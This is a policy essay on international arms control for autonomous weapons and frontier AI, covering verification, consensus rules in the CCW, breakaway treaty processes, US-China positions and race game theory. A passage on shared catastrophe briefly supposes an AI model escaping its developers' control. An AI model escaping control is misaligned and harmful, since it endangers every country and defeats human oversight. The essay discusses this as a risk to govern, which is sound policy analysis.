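Computing power helps to verify only a few rules on military AI. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes, for instance restrictions on training with weapons data. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications, which would include recognising a tank. Scher and Thiergart mention autonomous weapons only as a separate subject for regulation.

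Verification may be partly possible for general-purpose models that help armed forces plan strikes, because these models usually run in data centres, where inspectors could in principle examine records of their work. The records might show that a model had proposed a target, but not whether the officer who approved it had thought about the decision. Few governments would let foreign inspectors see such records. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. These checks might show that the equipment was not training a prohibited model, but they would not show how the army chose its targets.

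The difficulty of verification is therefore a much weaker reason to expect failure in talks on AI training than in talks on autonomous weapons. Verification would be just as hard as it is for autonomous weapons if the treaty also covered military uses of AI. An agreement limited to large training runs would avoid most of this difficulty, provided it covered military data centres, where a government could otherwise train whatever it liked.

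### How often states agree to inspections

Technical means of verification matter only if governments accept them, and the historical record is discouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups. In the strictest group, an independent body can check compliance. In the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. The third provides only for consultation when someone has a concern. The last group has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

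New agreements with independent verification have also become rare. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These counts should be read with caution. They give a treaty between nuclear powers the same weight as a minor regional pact. The 1990s were also unusual because the end of the Cold War made many agreements possible at once. A fall in verified treaties could partly reflect a fall in treaties overall. An agreement without oversight can also still hold, as the ban on blinding lasers has.

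Wan and colleagues suggest that the most durable inspection systems arose when rivals had a lot to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. AI may come to meet both conditions. Satellites can find the largest data centres but can't show what the chips inside are computing, so a government that feared a rival's next model would have reason to want inspectors there. But *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that most states gave AI security a fairly low priority, so they would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

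## Consensus, voting and the choice of forum

Governments have to agree on a text before they can accept inspections or any other limit, and the forum they choose determines how many states it takes to block agreement. Under a unanimity rule, every state has to vote in favour. Under consensus, nobody votes, and a proposal passes unless a state formally objects. Under majority voting, a proposal needs a set share of the votes. On matters of substance, disarmament conferences that allow voting usually require two thirds of the states present and voting, so abstentions don't count.

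Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity because a government can dislike a text and stay silent. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament office, describes how governments put their reservations on record instead of blocking a text. In July 2025, for example, the United States let a UN report on cybersecurity pass but dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Recording reservations saves the text but also lets each government pick the parts it accepts.

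### The fight over the agenda

In the CCW, the consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one state can stop a meeting before it starts. Russia did this on 16 November 2026, in a dispute that had little to do with autonomous weapons. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the dispute to the rights of observers.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the European Union, which attends CCW meetings as an observer, has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and wanted the chair to end the slot if any state complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, which sided with Russia on the treaty,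 also objected to these conditions. The week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting their agendas.

Russia had used the same tactic in March 2022, when it held up a five-day session of the expert group for two days. Delegates spent the other three in informal meetings. According to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, the CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Its president had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

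Allowing votes only on procedure, as the review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) do, would solve this problem. Such a rule would have saved time on the Monday in Geneva, but it wouldn't have helped on the Friday night, when the dispute was about substance.

### The night of 20 to 21 November

The final bargaining took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is by Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority had backed the proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The wording then changed as follows:

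| Time | Wording under discussion | What it meant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol", all in the square brackets that mark disputed text | Both key words were in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" | A treaty, but perhaps one with little new law |
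| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | A treaty was only one possible result |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The legal force of the text was a question for later |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No promise to negotiate, and no promise that the text would prohibit anything |

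Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. The second phrase comes almost word for word from the CCW's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

In this account, the treaty's supporters made nearly all the concessions, probably because they had more to lose. Without a new mandate that week, the talks would have ended. Supporters minded this much more than Russia did, so Russia could wait. A veto is most useful to the government that is happiest with no agreement, and a deadline adds to its advantage.

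The veto is also unequal in practice. In a 2022 report, Human Rights Watch argued that powerful states block proposals without hesitation, while smaller states hold back for fear of alienating allies or find that others ignore their objections.

### Would a two-thirds vote have changed the result?

The Swiss presidency defended the compromise by saying that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That was true that week. Under a two-thirds rule, however, 86 votes would have been enough for a mandate with all 128 parties voting, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 potential supporters.

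The real majority might have been smaller, because some of those states were only open to the idea and others may have relied on Russia to object for them. Ebo and Prizeman warn that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes this happening in the CCW, where Russia used its veto enthusiastically and others "quietly welcomed the cover". Still, a vote to start negotiations would probably have passed.

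A majority vote would not have bound the states that objected. Russia and the United States could have lost the vote, stayed out of the protocol and carried on as before. The consensus rule therefore helps explain why the willing states have no treaty, but not why the strongest military powers have accepted no limits, since they could have refused under any rule.

The willing states could have left at any time, because CCW members are free to negotiate elsewhere. Blanchard and Goussac's 2025 interviews with officials from every UN regional group suggest that the majority put up with the veto largely because it wanted the countries that held it to join. Many officials thought that no agreement could succeed without the states most likely to build the weapons, and most of them saw a process outside the UN as unlikely or undesirable until every option inside it had failed.

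### The case for consensus

Supporters of consensus similarly argue that military powers attend talks in which nobody can outvote them, and that they are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Some officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed said that the Geneva discussions had already influenced national positions on developing, buying and using autonomous weapons, even without a treaty. Others said that majority votes in the General Assembly can give a false impression of global agreement.

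NPT review conferences may adopt substantive decisions by a two-thirds vote, but they have never done so, even when this meant ending without an agreed document. Ebo and Prizeman explain that most governments would consider a decision adopted by vote politically weak, because nuclear-armed states that had voted against it could ignore it.

The defence of consensus has two weaknesses. First, a government can accept a text without joining the treaty. The United States accepted the text of the blinding-laser protocol in 1995 but did not become bound by it until 2009. Second, a state that never intends to join can still use its seat to weaken the text for everyone else. Consensus makes the most sense when an agreement would be useless without the objectors. If the agreement would do some good without them, the majority gives up a lot to keep them in the negotiations.

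### How the landmine and cluster-munition treaties left the CCW

Governments have twice given up on the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere, first on landmines. The CCW's first review conference ended in 1996 with complicated new restrictions on mines that fell far short of a ban. That October, 75 states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign a ban treaty by the end of 1997.

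The Ottawa process differed from the CCW in three main ways. Only states that signed a declaration committing them to a ban treaty that year could take full part in the final negotiations, while others could only observe. The talks had a deadline, and delegates could change the text by a two-thirds vote, though they never needed one. The United States took part but failed to get the exceptions it wanted, including one for a particular region, and stayed out of the treaty along with China and Russia. In December 1997, 121 states signed. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and 33 states remained outside.

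The Oslo process on cluster munitions followed the same model. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which don't explode on landing and injure people later. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon, CCW members failed to agree on negotiations. Norway announced on the last day of the conference that it would start its own. A small group of countries wrote the drafts and avoided square brackets, which mark disputed text, so that delegates didn't have to keep every weak alternative in the text from one meeting to the next. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the convention without a vote.

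More than half of the countries with stockpiles of cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, as did two thirds of the producers and users. China, Russia and the United States did not.

Human Rights Watch says the option of voting made delegates more flexible. That may be true, but the conditions for joining the talks probably mattered at least as much, because governments that have already promised to ban a weapon have fewer disagreements to settle by vote.

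The treaties have had large effects on their members. By 2022, members of the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Members of the cluster-munition treaty had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared, and there were no reports that any of them had used the weapons since the treaty was adopted.

The evidence about non-members is much weaker, and most of the claims come from people who campaigned for the treaties. Bonnie Docherty, who also wrote the Human Rights Watch report, argues in Just Security (2023) that stigma restrained states outside the cluster-munition treaty. Her main example is that the United States had not used the weapons since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen. But American restraint began five years before the treaty, so the treaty can at most have helped to sustain it. Russia and Ukraine, both non-members, have used cluster munitions since 2022.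 Docherty wrote in May 2023 that NATO states had refused to send any to Ukraine, but the United States agreed to send them that July.

A treaty without the main military powers can also lose the members that feel most threatened by those powers, even after working for decades. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine announced that they would leave the landmine treaty or suspend their participation, citing their security. All six border Russia, which never joined.

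Some states already have the experience to lead a similar breakaway process on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists the seven countries that proposed negotiations in October 2026: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All but Panama had helped to lead a breakaway process on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. Shortly before the November conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare another. A treaty made this way could bind its members and might stigmatise autonomous weapons that target people, but it would probably have less effect on the armies developing autonomous weapons fastest.

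### The General Assembly route

Governments can also vote without leaving the UN. The General Assembly's disarmament committee does so routinely, and in 2025 it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty by vote and open it for signature.

The UN General Assembly has twice adopted a text that a few states had blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that also works by consensus. Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it over India's opposition. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

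The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 did better. When Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text, some delegates argued that support from nearly everyone else amounted to consensus. The president of the conference ruled that it did not. Within a week, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force the next year. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a major power can later join a treaty it did not support at first.

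The Assembly can also start a negotiation itself. In 2016 it called a conference to write a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted one in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO country that took part, cast the vote against. No nuclear-armed state attended the conference, and none has joined the treaty.

If Russia or another state blocks the Geneva text on autonomous weapons in 2028, its supporters could take it to New York, as they did with the arms trade treaty. A finished draft would make this much easier, which is a reason to value even the weak mandate of November 2026. But the mandate also encourages delay, because it gives the CCW two more years, and Blanchard and Goussac found that governments were reluctant to start a formal process in New York before the CCW had finished its work.

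### A frontier AI treaty without the leading powers

The breakaway model worked for landmines partly because each new member did some good regardless of what others did. A country that cleared its minefields made its own people safer even if China kept its stockpile. Limits on frontier AI mostly lack this feature. If 150 governments without a leading developer promised not to train models above a certain size, few of them would give anything up, and the largest American and Chinese companies could keep training such models. There are some exceptions, such as the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but the company's American parent could move the work.

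Stigma would probably be weaker too, because a company can train a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing, whereas journalists can photograph unexploded bombs in a field.

Countries that don't lead in AI still control things the leading developers need, an advantage the landmine coalition did not have. A group that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could refuse to supply chips, memory or chip-making machines to countries that rejected inspections. The European Union could keep non-compliant models out of a market of about 450 million people. Governments could also inspect the data centres they host for foreign companies.

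These are real sources of leverage, but each has limits:

- **Chips and machines.** Withholding them would slow future growth but leave the chips that developers already have. The Dutch government already keeps ASML's most advanced machines from China, so it can't threaten to stop selling them. Against the United States the threat would be new, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all depend on American military protection.
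- **Markets.** A sales ban affects models that companies want to sell. It does not reach a model that a company uses only internally or supplies only to its own armed forces.
- **Data-centre sites.** A developer that dislikes one host's conditions can look for another host or build at home, although power and construction could delay it.

Together these countries could make an agreement harder to refuse and perhaps persuade the two powers to negotiate. They probably could not force either to stop.

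A deal between the United States and China looks like the quickest way to cover most leading developers, but it would leave nearly everyone else without a say. People in other countries would share the risks of an accident, and the two governments might design the limits to protect their own companies' lead. Governments that had no part in the deal would have less reason to help enforce it, even though enforcement might depend on their chip factories and ports.

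In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a wider conference. Their agreement made the treaty possible, but other governments still obtained changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty by a vote in 1968. Frustration over the disarmament promise was one of the main reasons that other states wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Smaller countries negotiating over AI would do better to ask for things they could check, such as seats on the inspection body or access to its findings.

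### Which forum for which agreement

A sensible rule is to give a veto only to states whose absence would defeat the agreement. For a cap on the largest training runs, the United States and China have a veto whatever the formal rule, because either can make the cap nearly useless by staying out. Requiring both to agree therefore makes a deal little harder to reach. Giving a veto to more than a hundred other governments would expose the talks to quarrels like the one over the EU's speaking time, with little benefit.

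| Kind of AI agreement | Most suitable forum | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on training the most capable models | US-China talks, followed by a treaty open to all that the General Assembly could adopt by vote | Nothing happens until the two powers agree |
| Conditions on the supply of chips and chip-making machines | A small group of supplier countries | Slow to take effect, and exposed to American pressure |
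| Bans on uses that each country can usefully stop at home, such as some kinds of AI surveillance | Willing states, on the Ottawa model | The governments most likely to abuse the technology may stay out |
| A statement of principles or a list of red lines | The General Assembly | No legal force |
| Shared definitions and testing methods | A broad consensus forum that can vote on procedure | One state can still delay the result |

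If an agreement needs frequent updating, the rule for making decisions after it takes effect matters as much as the rule for adopting it. States often return to consensus once they have a treaty. Members of the nuclear ban treaty made every decision at their first three meetings by consensus, although their rules allow a two-thirds vote. This can work among governments that broadly agree. Negotiators of an AI treaty between rivals would need to settle in advance when a vote can change a compute threshold, and whether the new threshold binds a member that voted against it.

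## Why leading powers resist binding limits

The choice of forum makes little difference if the strongest governments don't want binding limits. They may expect the technology to give them a military advantage. They may be willing to give it up but fear that rivals would cheat. Or they may object to other countries making rules for them, whatever the rules are. Diplomats tend to mix these reasons together in speeches, but each calls for a different remedy. Better inspections could win over a government that fears cheating, but they would not sway one that wants the weapon and would put off one that dislikes outside interference.

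### Positions in the weapons talks

The United States has explained its position most fully. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November 2026 in which the US government proposed that the expert group spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. The government argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, and that using autonomy well can reduce the danger to civilians. It added that a non-binding text can be adopted and updated more quickly than a treaty, which would create separate rules for the states that ratified it.

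The point about updating is fair, since the chemical weapons lists went so long without an addition. But five years is a long time to spend on a text whose main attraction is speed, especially when the group had just drafted most of one in thirty days of meetings. The complaint about separate rules applies to every CCW protocol, including the laser ban, which the United States joined.

The legal argument against binding limits is more serious. At an online meeting in May 2025, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). The American delegation said that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such, and that control is only one of several ways to obey the law. Australia agreed and the United Kingdom largely did, yet both supported the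 phrase. Austria replied that writing new rules is the job of states. So the American reading of the law is respectable, but it doesn't explain why the United States opposed the phrase, because a government can accept a duty it regards as new.

The opposition also predates the Trump administration's return. In 2023, under President Biden, US officials called a ban premature and too narrow, and worried that a treaty would put the countries that complied with it at a disadvantage (Breaking Defense, *‘Not the right time’*, 2023). This is the clearest American statement of the fear that other countries would cheat. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States complained that governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. The description that the expert group adopted in September 2026 addressed much of that complaint, but the United States still opposed a treaty.

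The United States does not object to international talks on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the expert group, where it has a veto, was "the best forum" for the subject.

Russia's arguments against limits have changed more than its position. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Russia described autonomous weapons in 2022 as future systems not yet on the battlefield, and it has called limits premature. By November 2026 it was relying on the claim that existing law already governs them. JURIST reports that Russia also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In May 2025 Russia accepted that limits on targets, area and duration can all count as human control, but it wanted each state to choose its own methods.

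Russia objects in part to observers criticising member states. Its delegate told the conference's preparatory committee that the decision confirming the rules of procedure would be "null and void" if observers accused member states, according to an unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Two months later, Russia blocked the November agenda over observers' speaking rights. A government fighting a war and facing accusations over it has reasons to dislike international scrutiny that have little to do with autonomous weapons.

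Neither Russia nor the United States sounded hostile as the text neared completion. On 3 September 2026, the Russian delegate called the latest draft a step in the right direction, and the US delegate said that what remained was "really a technical exercise" of stating the law correctly, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. The next day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that opposition from the two countries had put agreement in doubt. The surviving version covers only humanitarian law, not all international law, and no longer mentions ethics, according to Human Rights Watch. Løvold describes the process as "death by a thousand paper cuts", a phrase linked to a Washington Post report that September.

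China still says it wants a treaty once governments agree on definitions and scope, but in November 2025 it abstained in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Gerald Mako, who analysed the Chinese statements for the Lieber Institute, thinks this position lets the government advocate human control while leaving its army room to develop autonomous weapons. The description agreed in September 2026 met at least part of China's stated condition, so China's conduct in 2027 should show how much the condition mattered.

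India prefers a political commitment based on the 11 guiding principles of 2019 and asks other states not to stigmatise the technology. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023, arguing that a second process would duplicate the work in Geneva, though it was not among the five opponents in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment explains India's position mostly in military terms: India has long, remote borders, worries about militants crossing them, and wants systems that keep working when an enemy cuts communications. Carnegie also cites a precedent for starting with a political text, the General Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space, which came four years before the Outer Space Treaty.

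Israel has published less about its reasons. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters reporting, states that Israel, like the United States and Russia, considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that Israel's mission in Geneva has said it supports multilateral discussions and uses data technologies in full accordance with international law.

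Four of the five governments therefore say that existing law is enough or that a treaty would be premature. China says neither, but it also wants to wait. None of them says openly that it wants the weapons too much to limit them, but the weapons are clearly useful. Blanchard explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that they can operate without a radio link, make up for a shortage of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose. In Ukraine, Russia has deployed about 3,000 Veter drones, which can find and attack targets by themselves, according to figures in the KSL article. Military advantage probably explains most of the resistance, since it would lead all five governments to delay whatever their views on law. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Russia's quarrel with observers suggests that the dislike of outside interference is also real.

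### Why inspections can be dangerous to accept

Inspection is the usual remedy for fear of cheating, but it can itself be a threat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a theory of arms control on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They start from the observation that when two rivals both arm, they often end up with the same balance of power as before and less money. The rivals could have agreed to that balance and saved the money, yet such agreements are very rare.

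One explanation is that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but an enemy can use the same transparency to learn where to strike or how weak the other side is. Two states can make a deal only if each can safely allow enough access for the other to detect cheating in time. If either can't, any inspection strong enough to be useful is too dangerous to accept, even when both governments want the limit.

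After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq got rid of nearly all its banned weapons but kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to attack the government. This fear had some basis. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Iraq's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' sites.

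The Cold War nuclear treaties were made under the opposite conditions. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering the other country, so *c* was low. Each side also had submarines that would survive even if the enemy knew where every silo was, so *s* was fairly high.

Different kinds of inspection would put autonomous weapons and AI data centres in quite different positions:

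| What inspectors see | What it shows about compliance | What a rival could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weapon's targeting software | Whether this copy can choose its own targets today | Build decoys and learn which sensors to jam |
| The number and location of AI chips | The largest model the country could train | Estimate its strength and choose sites to sabotage |
| Power use and network traffic | Whether a large training run is probably under way | Learn the size and timing of the next model |
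| The code, data and finished model | Whether a particular run broke the rules | Copy the model |

For weapons software, *c* is very high and *s* is close to zero. An inspector who read the Harpy's library of hostile radars would learn which radars it ignores. Inspectors would also need almost permanent access, because software is easy to replace. Mako notes that China reveals very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, and that other major powers reveal similarly little.

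However, the trade-off can't explain the stalled talks by itself. The CCW has no inspectors, so a government that feared only exposing its secrets could have joined a protocol with little risk. But without inspectors, the protocol would have done nothing to reassure a government that feared others would cheat.

For data centres, how much an inspection reveals depends on the rule. Inspectors might be able to verify a limit on the size of training runs using only chip counts and sensor readings, which reveal much less than the model itself. Satellites already find the largest sites, so declaring them reveals little. A rule about what a model can do would require inspectors to test the model, and even a neutral facility that released only the results would have to keep the model from leaking. There may therefore be an overlap between *c* and *s* for limits on training. The overlap would be smaller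 for military data centres, where even the timing of a project might be secret.

### American and Chinese interests in frontier AI

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models, so the gap between unreleased ones could be larger or smaller.

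Even a small lead affects which limits each country would accept. Suppose American and Chinese developers improve their models at the same speed, and a treaty sets a ceiling that neither has reached. American developers would reach it first and stop. Chinese developers would reach it seven months later, and the American lead would be gone even though everyone had obeyed the treaty. A freeze, under which all developers stop on the same day, would preserve the lead until the freeze ended. A government should therefore prefer a freeze if it is ahead and a ceiling if it is behind. The Soviet Union similarly objected that the Baruch Plan would preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons.

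The United States might resist a treaty ceiling on advanced AI even with perfect verification, because the country would lose its advantage. Fear of cheating strengthens that resistance. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones secretly continued, China would catch up after seven months and then move ahead.

The United States has also tried to protect its lead without an agreement. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. But in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), China still objected in September 2026 that American controls held back its companies.

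Export controls give the United States less reason to negotiate a treaty if it thinks they can slow China on their own. China would probably ask for relief from the controls in return for accepting limits, and granting it would shrink the lead that the controls were meant to protect. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose output foreign inspectors would find harder to count. But they give the United States something to trade, which it lacked in the weapons talks.

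The US and Chinese governments have spoken about international AI rules in very different tones. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Before President Xi's visit to Washington that September, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. At the White House, Xi said that governments had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025.

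Xi's remark is encouraging, but it commits China to very little. A country that is behind in AI gives up less by praising limits than the leader does, and in Geneva China has supported a treaty on autonomous weapons for years without helping to start negotiations. How China would respond to a binding limit on AI, with inspectors at Chinese data centres, is unknown.

The other three governments matter less here because none has a developer at the frontier. In July 2025, Russia and India joined China and other BRICS members in a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed national sovereignty. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws. Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, as did the United States under Biden. Both governments were therefore willing to sign a binding AI agreement that did not cover their armed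 forces. This suggests that they do not oppose international rules as such, although the Trump administration may.

### Whether opponents of weapons rules will oppose AI rules

The simplest reason to expect the same outcome for AI is that the same governments are involved. The American arguments against a weapons treaty apply to AI with little change: existing law is enough, voluntary rules are quicker to update, and states should not hamper useful innovation. The stakes are also higher, because autonomy improves some weapons, while frontier AI could improve intelligence work, cyber operations, weapons design and the civilian economy. A government that refused a weapons protocol that did not require inspections seems unlikely to accept limits with inspections on something more valuable.

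However, the states that matter for advanced AI are not quite the same. Russia has no developer near the frontier, so it could not stop other countries from agreeing on a ceiling for training, though it could later undermine the agreement by hosting developers who wanted to escape the rules. American policy can also change, as US votes in the General Assembly did, but the favourable votes did not mean support for a treaty, which the Biden administration opposed even as it cast them.

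Higher stakes increase the reward for cheating, but they also increase the harm a government might suffer if nobody accepted limits.

Another reason to doubt the comparison is that private companies lead in frontier AI, and some of their heads have asked for restraint. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Arms manufacturers have not usually described their products this way. Trump and Xi also jointly addressed such warnings for the first time at the September summit, according to The Business Times.

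But company leaders also want their competitors restrained, and they often ask for help in staying ahead. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws, arguing in part that they were competing with China. Companies also don't have the final say. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits in February 2026 as a sign that the department is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards of its own. Still, a government with the power to punish a company for setting limits could use that power to impose them.

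The small number of countries at the frontier also helps, since an agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the leading developers. However, the two are each other's main rival, so the negotiation would involve fewer states but more distrust. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles, but their forces were roughly similar in size and they could count silos by satellite. As training becomes cheaper, more countries will also be able to reach any fixed ceiling, and an agreement between two countries will no longer be enough.

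The weapons talks are most useful as a guide to limits on military uses of AI, where the United States and Russia have already rejected measures weaker than a treaty with inspections. They are a much poorer guide to a cap on very large training runs, because Russia's objection would matter little and inspectors would have something they could measure. The main obstacle to such a cap is likely to be the United States, which would lose its lead even if China complied fully.

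## Humanitarian harm and shared catastrophe as reasons to cooperate

A government that would lose its lead by accepting a limit on AI needs a strong reason to accept one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly argued on humanitarian grounds that the weapons may kill civilians by mistake or leave a machine to decide who dies. The people in danger mostly live where the fighting is, and few are citizens of the country that launched the weapon. That country's leaders may regret the deaths but are little harmed by them.

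Some of the harm that people fear from frontier AI would also strike the state responsible for it. A model that escaped its developers' control could be as dangerous to their own country as to any other, so even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have reason to prevent it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. An engineered virus would also cross borders within days.

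Humanitarian harm and shared catastrophe overlap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that autonomous weapons could disable an enemy's nuclear command systems or provoke escalation, which would endanger everyone. Self-interest also played a part in the humanitarian ban on blinding lasers. But a shared danger doesn't always restrain governments. The Soviet Union ran its secret biological weapons programme even though a contagious weapon could have spread back to its own people. Its leaders presumably thought they could contain the danger, so much depends on how large a government believes a risk to be.

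### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers are invented and measure how much better or worse off a state is than if both held back. A state that races alone gains 8, and the state it leaves behind loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do, so each state's expected loss from catastrophe is 10 in the first case and 15 in the second. The table also shows what happens if the risks are half as large, or if all the harm falls on third parties.

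| What happens | Risk of 10% (one racer) or 15% (two) | Risk of 5% or 7.5% | No risk to either state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 |
| This state is left behind | −10 − 10 = −20 | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 |
| Both race | −15 | −7.5 | 0 |

With the larger risks, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that races while its rival holds back gets −2 instead of 0. But mutual racing is stable too. If the rival races, holding back gives −20 and racing gives −15, because a second racer adds only five percentage points of risk and avoids being left behind. Both states would much rather be at 0 than at −15, but neither can get there alone. This is a coordination game, and with these payoffs each state will hold back if it is more than about 71% confident that the other will too. Inspections would help by raising that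 confidence, even if they never led to a punishment.

Halving the risks turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing now gives a state 3 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −7.5 instead of −15 if its rival races, so it does better by racing in either case. Both states end up at −7.5, although they would prefer the 0 they would get by both holding back. Trust isn't enough to prevent this, because each state would break an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it. People who favour racing usually describe AI this way. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, which disputes the description, sums up their argument as "if we don't build it, then they will".

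The last column is closer to the case of autonomous weapons. A state gains 8 by racing alone and avoids a loss of 10 by racing when its rival does, so both states race and end up where they started. Harm to civilians doesn't change the result unless a government chooses to count it.

Restraint is stable in this game only if both governments believe that one of them racing alone would create a risk of catastrophe above 8%. If only one government believes this, its rival will race, and the first government will then do better by racing too.

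Several researchers have found much the same pattern in more general models. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) measure the temptation to race as the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If rushing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 50 more than second, the temptation is 10. Restraint is then stable only if the expected harm from catastrophe exceeds 10. Mutual racing also remains stable at any level of danger, because Abraham and colleagues assume that two racers create no more risk than one.

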